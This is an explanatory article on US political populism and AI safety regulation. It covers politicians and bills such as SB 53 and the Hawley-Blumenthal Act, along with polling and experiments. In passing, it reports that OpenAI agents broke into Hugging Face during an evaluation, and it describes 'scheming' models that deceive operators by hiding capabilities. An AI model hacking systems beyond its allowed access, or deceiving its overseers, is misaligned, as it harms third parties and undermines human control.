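# Political populism and AI safety regulation

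## What populism and AI safety regulation mean

Populism is a view of politics as a conflict between an honest people and a corrupt elite. AI safety regulation means laws to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Until recently, researchers, companies and a few legislators argued over AI safety, while populists focused on other issues. That changed in the United States during 2025 and 2026, as politicians on the left and the right began to describe AI as something billionaires were doing to everyone else. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both warned of unchecked tech "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation to slow the technology down, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. Many safety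 advocates (the researchers, organisations and donors whose main aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI) also want slower and more closely supervised development, though their main worry is different.

### Populism, with and without AI

Political scientists disagree about what kind of thing populism is. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde gave the most influential account in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), which defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. The division is moral, because populists condemn the elite for betraying the people, not merely for being rich or mistaken. Mudde calls the ideology "thin" because it covers little beyond who ought to rule. Populists take their positions on tax, immigration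 or the testing of computer systems from a fuller ideology such as socialism or nationalism, so Sanders and Bannon can oppose the same elite but propose different remedies.

Kurt Weyland, in *Clarifying a Contested Concept* (2001), defended a rival account of populism as a political strategy. An individual leader seeks or exercises power through the direct support of large numbers of mostly unorganised followers, with no party or other institution between them. The leader's beliefs hardly matter under this definition.

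Who counts as a populist on AI depends on the definition. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* compares Bannon with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Casar wants Congress to legislate limits on concentrated power and fund regulators to enforce them. Bannon wants a president to wield power directly against the tech industry. Both men are populists by Mudde's definition. Bannon's plan fits Weyland's definition far better than Casar's does, because the kind of leader Weyland describes bypasses statutes and standing agencies. Mudde's definition is more useful for sorting demands about AI, because most people who make them don't lead a mass following. Weyland's matters where a rule would depend on one president's will.

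Populists do not always oppose AI safety regulation, even though experts would run it, because a populist can trust scientists while distrusting the executives who employ them. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Sanders called at the Assembly for an immediate pause in AI development until scientists establish clear safety rules.

In *AI populism's warning shots*, published in her newsletter jasmi.news in April 2026, the technology writer Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as both a normal technology and "an elite political project to be resisted." In this worldview, out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public for the sake of layoffs and surveillance. Sun adds that AI populists do not much care whether a chatbot is useful to them personally or whether driverless taxis are somewhat safer than human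 drivers. They object to the social change that the technology brings, so such evidence does not change their view.

The populism in Sun's account has some of the thinness that Mudde described. Sun argues that because nobody knows how fast AI is moving or where it will end up, politicians can use it to justify almost any policy they already wanted. Her example on the left is Sanders, who treats AI as a new reason to introduce public health insurance for all or a tax on billionaires.

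A month later, Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, objected that most people are not forming a new worldview about AI. In a passage reproduced in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he argues that they see AI as an extension of an already unequal system, and that "AI populism" is just populism. Precariat Musings agrees, and argues that people in English-speaking countries judge AI through their memories of deindustrialisation, stagnant wages and expensive housing, whereas the Chinese are more cheerful about AI because they trust their elites to share the gains. The essay cites no survey for this, and the countries differ in many ways besides trust in elites.

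Sun and Merchant are closer than they first appear. Sun doubts that the conflict can end peacefully without a "grand bargain" that meaningfully redistributes the gains from AI. They differ over what a voter's dislike of AI reveals. Merchant has in mind students who boo when a speaker mentions AI because they see it as a threat to their prospects. Such a student may have no opinion about how a company should test its most powerful model, and a law on testing would not address the complaint. "AI populism" is therefore a fair name for what some politicians and organisers argue, but it is too broad a description of everyone who tells a pollster that they dislike AI.

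### What safety rules require

Safety rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The mildest rule is disclosure, which requires a company to write and publish its own plan for managing severe risks and lets the state act if the company doesn't follow it. Incident reporting goes a little further by requiring the company to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's claims. Hindustan Times reports that one bill in the House of Representatives would require AI firms to use third-party evaluators and would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk.

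Stricter rules apply before a model is released. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their frontier models before deployment, so that the department could judge how likely various "adverse scenarios" are. This description comes from *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile article in Reason that also interprets the bill as a route to nationalising the technology. Licensing is stricter than review because a company may not release a model until the government approves it. In a May 2026 letter from the conservative group Humans First, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies called for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems. A ban is stricter still.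 Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, though Hindustan Times considers their use of the term vague.

The burden of proof changes along this range. Under a disclosure law, a company may release any model as long as it is honest about its precautions. To use a suspension power, the government must show that a model is dangerous. Under licensing, the company must show that its model is safe enough, and under a ban it cannot release the model even if it proves the model is safe.

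The two best-known American AI safety laws are among the milder forms of regulation. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months later, both rely on disclosure and incident reports.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the fullest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold after amendments in 2026 |
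| What a company must publish | A framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk; a report with each new frontier model | Its safety framework |
| What it must report | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
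| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The starting date for New York's law comes from Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Only California's law was therefore in force in early December 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes a chatbot that harms one child and a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, however many it rejects. Neither state requires a company to get permission before it releases a model.

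California's law has a gap even for the kind of incident it seems meant to cover. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not apply, according to Hindustan Times, because the break-in happened during an "evaluation phase" designed to elicit bad behaviour. According to the same article, both state laws would have been bolder without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political committee that the tech industry funds. New York's legislature had originally voted for fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations.

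Much of what legislators call AI regulation is not safety regulation in this sense. Hawley's GUARD Act would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors. Casar has a bill against using personal data to set individual prices and wages. Other laws deal with deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Reason suggested in April 2026 that Republican bills tend to regulate the underlying technology and Democratic ones its misuse by individuals, but the ban that Sanders and Casar want does not fit that pattern. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with money from the AI company Anthropic. He told Hindustan Times that a bipartisan federal bill may need a compromise over whether to cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

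### Six American camps

In *The AI factions*, Kate Gage (2026), executive director of the American Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people who fight over these laws into six camps. The tech right, made up of investors, executives and officials close to the Trump administration, sees regulation itself as the problem, believing that it entrenches incumbents and helps China, and wants one federal law to override state laws. The AI safety camp thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that frontier companies lack binding rules. The AI ethics camp focuses on the harm that AI already does. Texas Public Radio gives the examples of biased facial recognition and hiring systems, the exploitation of workers and mass surveillance.

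AI populists, a left-wing camp in Gage's scheme, think the problem is who controls AI. MAGA populists, who come from Trump's base, fear for jobs and children, and some also fear for the soul. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* reports Bannon's warning of a "techno-feudalism" that would turn ordinary Americans into "digital serfs", and Hawley's attacks on "transhumanism", the wish to enhance humans with machines. Pragmatists, the sixth camp, shape the text of bills and leave campaigns to others, which suggests they see the problem as how to write rules that can pass and work.

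The camps use the same words for different things, so a politician who promises only "AI safety" has committed to very little. An earlier edition of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, lists what "safety" means to four camps: the AI safety camp uses it for the risk of extinction, AI ethics for bias and discrimination, and MAGA populists for the protection of children, while the tech right sees it as a disguise for rules that favour established companies.

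This is one organisation's classification, and others divide the groups differently. Texas Public Radio separates "safetyists", who do research and publicly call for regulation, from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement who mostly fund such work. It counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on extinction risk, among the effective altruists, while Gage places him in the safety camp, at odds with effective altruism's main funder. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three camps among conservatives alone. It describes one, the "Skeptics", as mostly religious and populist, but includes Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, the governors of Florida and Utah, whom it considers closer to the party establishment.

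People also change their positions. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* mapped the dispute in September 2026 and included a category for those who had "shifted". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation of powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable, but after the Hugging Face break-in he said it might be time to slow down. Gage warns that positions and alliances shift quickly, and she revises the guide to keep up.

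Gage drew the division that matters most here in the earlier edition. She wrote that AI populists start from the question "who has power?", while every other camp starts from "what is AI?" That is too neat for the MAGA populists, who also talk a great deal about power. Bannon has said that AI must be "put in the control of humans and not the four horsemen of the apocalypse", by which he means the chief executives of the leading AI firms. He is at least as worried about which humans control AI as he is about machines escaping human control, though a safety advocate who heard only the first half of his sentence would take it to be about machines escaping.

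Populists are mainly concerned with who controls AI, while safety advocates focus on what it may do, and a law can address one concern without the other. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still be owned by the same few people and free to sell software that replaces whole offices of workers. Casar's bill on prices and wages would take a source of power away from companies, but it would not reveal whether a new model can help to build a biological weapon. Government approval before release might partly address both concerns, since it places a public authority above the company and requires that authority to examine the model. It is unclear how far a movement formed around control of AI can deliver rules that settle what AI may do.

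## How AI became a target of anger at elites

Americans were worried about AI well before politicians made an issue of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 52% in June 2026. The populist campaigns of 2025 and 2026 therefore drew on existing worry. People seem to have since connected that worry to particular harms and to a few very rich men, and come to see the government as being on those men's side. The evidence for this change is uneven, and weakest on whether the anger decides votes.

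### Jobs, electricity bills and children

The most common grievance is about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released in March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 56% of voters thought AI hurt American job creation, while 21% thought it helped.

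Far fewer people said AI had harmed them personally. In the same Fox News poll, 30% said AI hurt their personal lives, 26% said it helped, and 43% saw no difference. Among voters under 30, 45% said in January that AI had helped them and 28% that it had harmed them, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026), but in April more of them saw harm than help in every area the pollsters asked about. These are small subgroups drawn from about 1,000 voters, so the figures are rough. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports rising concern in this age group. Much of the grievance about jobs concerns losses people expect. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, 58, who was still driving his own truck, said he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night along his interstate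 in Minnesota.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, use enormous amounts of power. Birnbaum and Allison reported in June 2026 that voters increasingly blamed AI for electricity bills that had risen by as much as 267%, though the typical household's increase was smaller. *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) found that Americans in electoral battlegrounds also held utility companies and other heavy users of power, such as cryptocurrency, responsible.

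Opposition to data centres grew quickly once people had heard of them. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported that in December 2025 most Americans had heard little or nothing about them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* later found that 61% opposed new ones nearby, up 12 points since early spring, while views of AI in general had not changed. A nearby building site gave people something specific to oppose, and in some places to vote on.

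Fears about chatbots and children are harder to measure. In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, the foreign-policy scholar Lissner (2026) describes meetings with more than 300 Americans, many from swing states, in late 2025. She planned to ask about America's role in the world, but they wanted to discuss AI. Some worried that regulation did too little to protect children, and others that AI was eroding education and people's ability to think for themselves. Her participants weren't a random sample, and she was urging Democrats to take up the issue, but the participants raised AI without prompting, which poll respondents can rarely do.

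### Finding someone to blame

People who fear for their jobs sometimes blame foreigners rather than the machine or its owner. *Misattributed blame*, an analysis of a nationally representative American survey from 2016, found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and favour restrictions on immigration, even after the analysis controlled for the standard explanations of those views. A single survey can't prove that automation caused these opinions, but it suggests that a good deal of anxiety about machines became anger at foreigners in the year Trump first won the presidency.

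It is easier to blame particular people for AI because the people who make it are few and famous. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and politics at Cornell University, told Birnbaum and Allison that AI feels out of people's control and "in the hands of these tech titans". Many Americans were already suspicious of elites. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 64% of Americans agreed that the country is rigged for the elite. The pollsters linked this result to AI by presenting it under the heading "AI & the Populist Moment", but the question did not mention AI. More direct evidence comes from a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, in which 68% of respondents believed that AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, according to the blog essay *Artificial Debates*.

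AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the general public. The same essay cites a Pew study that asked both groups matching questions. It found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. AI experts are a much wider group than the executives whom populists attack. Still, someone who expects nothing from AI, and hears that the people closest to it expect a great deal, has some reason to think the technology belongs to those people.

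Critics can also quote the executives' own warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that "there is going to be real pain" and that whole categories of jobs will disappear. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI "will eliminate jobs". In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire uses both remarks to argue that current policy cannot last. Earlier, in May 2023, Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

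Politicians quote such warnings back at them, sometimes changing the meaning. At a Senate hearing that same month, Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman had written about extinction, but Blumenthal suggested he might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own worst fear.

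*Artificial Debates* raises the question of why anyone is building AI if it takes jobs, helps terrorists and might kill everyone. The essay argues that the industry has no answer ready, because it presents AI as inevitable and has never made a case for it to the public. Populists can ask the question without deciding whether the danger is unemployment or extinction, so it can appeal to both safety advocates and anti-corporate campaigners.

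### A government on the industry's side

Anger at rich men becomes anger at a political elite when the state appears to work for those men. Lissner lists the main evidence that critics of the Trump administration can cite. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI safety rules. In July 2025 he published a plan to speed up AI development and data centre construction, and in December he signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws he considered too onerous. Lissner adds that the agenda looks designed to benefit the tech moguls who helped him to power and still fund him. By Birnbaum and Allison's count, the industry has pledged $275 million for the midterm campaigns.

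Some of the administration's allies openly scorned the fear that AI would destroy jobs. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called it "a Luddite idea" on a popular business podcast in June 2026. Graduates at the University of Arizona had recently booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for bringing up AI in a commencement speech.

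In an AP poll shortly before the midterms, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Fox News found in January that 63% of voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, but that figure had hardly moved since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Trump's closeness to the industry gave people evidence for a suspicion they already held. That suspicion is awkward for anyone who wants safety rules, because about eight in ten Americans told AP that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, yet most voters doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

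### How much AI matters to voters

Measures of an issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters regardless of which side they take, depend heavily on how pollsters ask about it. When Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the single biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI, and 3% put it second. Voters mention AI a little more often when they can name several issues. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025), a survey of 1,000 registered voters by a Democratic-aligned firm, 7% placed AI among their top five priorities.

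More voters call AI important when a survey doesn't make them choose between issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, Democrats more often than Republicans. But AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and 84% called the economy very important. About four in ten voters wanted the next Congress to give high priority to AI laws, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, half as many as wanted it to bring down living costs. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the top issues in Gallup's polling.

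Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, as WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports. This is the most impressive figure, but it comes from the easiest question, because respondents only had to consider AI. In an election, they must also weigh the candidate's party and positions on other issues, such as abortion. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) has the same limit. In its poll of 3,000 midterm voters, the progressive position on AI had a double-digit lead, but many people who preferred that position will have voted based on other issues.

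AI has become more important to voters, but from a low starting point. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January and found that its importance had grown more than that of any other issue in the previous year. In March the firm ranked it 30th of 40 and found that its importance was still growing fastest. In April only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in November, which is consistent with polls that make respondents choose between issues.

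These figures probably understate AI's influence somewhat, because a voter who names the cost of living may be thinking of an electricity bill, and one who names corruption may be thinking of Silicon Valley's campaign money. But that influence would do little for safety rules in particular. Constituents are likely to complain to a legislator who votes against cheaper electricity, but probably not to one who votes against outside audits of frontier models.

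### What experiments have found

Several research teams have tried to find out whether a message about AI changes what people do, which polls cannot show. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most saw AI as replacing labour rather than creating it. Those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even when the researchers controlled for political and demographic differences. However, the survey was conducted in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), well before most people had used a chatbot, and the causation could run in either direction.

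The team therefore ran two experiments on nationally representative samples, one with 1,202 people in Britain and a repeat with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI replaces jobs, others that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. Fear of job loss may therefore lead people to give up rather than join a popular movement. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that it could help to tell people that AI's future is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. Populists also tell people this, in angrier language, but the experiments did not test a message that blames anyone.

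A larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring action. In late 2024, some of its 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, while a control group saw none. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by about 3 points. Around 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but about 3% did. When 2,991 of the respondents were surveyed again about two months later, the effect on policy views had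 disappeared.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that populist parties have little to gain from extreme messages about AI, because the public holds moderate views on it. *Artificial Debates* predicts instead that an opportunist will eventually build a movement around a demand to ban AI. American politics has since moved towards the second prediction, with Sanders and Bannon both campaigning on the issue. Their campaigns don't refute the experiment, which tested one short text before rising electricity bills had become a national story. Its finding is still a reason not to take a politician's enthusiasm for the issue as proof that voters share it.

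Prices may matter to people as much as jobs do. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues in the American Journal of Political Science, reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between or rate invented options whose features vary independently and at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the answer. Here the options were offshoring (moving work abroad) and generative AI, with different consequences for jobs and prices. Respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to employment in every scenario.

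This result is consistent with electricity bills being a powerful grievance, although the experiment was not about electricity. It also implies that people would view AI more favorably if it made goods cheaper. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring, which is surprising because Democrats are more hostile to AI than Republicans in 2026 polls. Attitudes that can change that quickly were probably not very firm.

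*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them by their beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI. The most worried respondents, a sizeable group, thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. They tended to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. That preference is closer to what Sanders and Bannon offer than to retraining, the political centre's usual proposal. None of these studies measured how people voted, and the closest any of them came to measuring political action was counting the 3% who signed a petition.

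### The comparison with the Luddites

Friedberg's insult refers to the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in England in the 1810s. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes technologies that help workers do more from technologies that replace them. He argues that workers have good reason to resist being replaced, because the long-run gains may arrive too late for them. Whether they succeed depends on political power. Earlier rulers had often blocked machines for fear of unrest, but by the Luddites' time the British government sided with the manufacturers and sent in troops.

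The present backlash fits Frey's account in some respects. Fear of replacement is the most common complaint, and the government has again taken the manufacturers' side. But some complaints, such as those about electricity bills and children's conversations with chatbots, are not about jobs, and the young voters who say AI has helped them are hardly its victims so far. The backlash is also much larger than the Luddites' was. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* estimates that there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, at a time when British textiles employed up to a million people. It says they were mainly skilled workers whose trades had once enjoyed legal protection. They had a great deal to lose, while most of AI's tens of millions of American critics have not yet lost anything to it. These critics can also vote, which the Luddites could not.

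Frey's reasoning implies that opposition to AI should harden if it begins to replace workers in large numbers, and that those workers would have political means the Luddites lacked. The experiments by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs give some reason to expect that workers would instead resign themselves to being replaced.

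## What the populist right wants on AI

On the American right, most of those who speak for workers afraid of AI support Donald Trump but dislike his AI policy. They argue that AI companies endanger workers, children and the country, and that the men who run those companies have influence with the president. Some of the rules they propose are stricter than any AI law now in force in the United States. Steve Bannon and his allies want Trump to impose them by executive action, though Trump has usually sided with the industry.

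### Workers, children and the nation

Bannon makes the broadest accusation. He has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. He also thinks the industry has got inside the government. According to Straight Arrow News, he compared the technology executives on show at Trump's last inauguration to an enemy surrendering on the battleship Missouri, with Trump as the general accepting the surrender. Bannon says they never really surrendered and are now "inside the wire". In this account Trump is the executives' target rather than their partner, so Bannon can attack the policy without attacking the president.

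Josh Hawley talks more about particular harms. When he introduced a bill on AI testing in September 2025, he said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI", according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). To promote his GUARD Act on AI companions, he held a press conference about chatbots that had told children how to hurt or kill themselves, according to his office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*.

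Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has focused on families and household bills. In December 2025 he proposed a state "AI bill of rights" that would let parents see their children's conversations with chatbots, and measures to stop utilities from passing data centres' costs on to residents. Financial Express reports that James Fishback, a candidate in the state's 2026 Republican primary for governor, attracted many young men with racial provocations and a call to ban data centres.

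Michael Toscano, a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said in November 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because David Sacks, the venture capitalist who then advised the president on AI, represented an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) also quotes Toscano advising Trump to listen to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers.

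Some religious conservatives object to AI for a reason that safety testing cannot address. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that many Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god" and compare it to idolatry. If the problem is that people put AI in the place of God or a human being, making it more reliable will not help and may increase the temptation to do so.

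### The Humans First letter

The letter that Bannon and other Trump allies signed in May 2026 asked the president to make government testing and approval compulsory by executive order, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Humans First organised the letter. Its slogan is that technology should serve humans and not replace them. About three dozen of the more than 60 signatories were church leaders. Toscano and Amy Kremer, the Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First, also signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that has campaigned for AI regulation for years.

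Much of the letter could have come from a safety advocate. The signatories warned that the most powerful systems could already, or would soon, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They wanted the government to treat frontier models with the same care as nuclear materials, which it strictly controls, and aircraft, which it certifies. The populist part is their criticism of the companies. They objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, and complained that some firms had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values.

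The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for approval, but aviation regulators certify aircraft against detailed standards that took decades to develop. Nobody has agreed on comparable standards for frontier models, so an official deciding whether to approve one would rely heavily on personal judgement. Under an executive order, that official would also answer to the president, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

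Axios reported that even White House officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. Republican voters seem closer to Bannon. Kahn cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of them favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The figures deserve some caution because the institute wants such rules and one of its officials signed the letter. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM that he was unsure the letter would achieve anything by itself. He thought a coalition that could fund candidates and talk to church groups had a better chance of pushing back, starting at the local level.

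### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory evaluation, though in a weaker form than the letter's. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

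These developers would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Energy Department. On request, they would also have to give the secretary the model's code, training data, details of its design and training, and its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Nobody could release a covered model to outsiders, even as free open source, without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas California caps its penalties.

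The department would then offer classified tests, in which specialists would attack a model as a sophisticated criminal might. They would estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", and the developer would receive a formal report. Such incidents include a loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

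That last item puts the populist worry and the safety advocates' worry into one legal definition. It would be much harder to test for than the others, because an evaluator can try to make a model help with an attack on a power station but cannot reproduce a labour market in a laboratory. The definition of losing control is also very broad, since it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as ordinary software does every day.

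The bill requires developers to take part in the programme, but a company that gave the secretary everything requested could still release a model that had done badly in every test. A requirement for approval might come later, because the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Reason's hostile reading of the bill as a route to nationalisation therefore has some basis in the text, although the bill itself nationalises nothing and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

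Safety advocates have reason to like the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works to prevent extinction from AI, calls it "a big step in the right direction". Its main criticisms are that the permanent plan need not deal with superintelligence developed abroad, and that companies need not disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The second criticism may be slightly too strong, because the bill counts someone who has taken steps to start a training run as a developer, and the secretary might therefore be able to demand information before training begins. But the ban applies only to release outside the company, and models can do harm before then, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

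The two senators nevertheless cited such break-ins when they asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) describes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the elections. In the Senate, the bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wants lighter rules.

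### Making companies pay for harm

Hawley has since put more effort into liability, which makes a company pay after something has gone wrong. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued at a 30 September hearing he chaired on "rogue" AI agents that agents are products, and that their makers should be responsible if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. He had already joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill to let people sue over harm from AI under product liability law.

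A week after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would apply the federal law against hacking to AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had raised the difficulty that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. The bill would remove that difficulty. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took care.

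Hawley's argument for liability does not depend on whether AI could cause human extinction. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said at the hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he was tired of executives who offered "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". This makes liability easier to defend to voters who think the extinction warnings are far-fetched. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than to prevent damage it could afford to pay for.

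### The tech right's case

The tech right's main argument is about China. Sacks believes that the United States is in a race for advanced AI that it may need to win, and that regulation would slow only the American side. Cruz told Axios that the values of whichever nation wins will dominate AI. If they are right, safety advocates should also weigh the risks of safety rules, because a delay in California does nothing to restrain a laboratory in Beijing, and the first very powerful systems might belong to a government that cares less about American safety.

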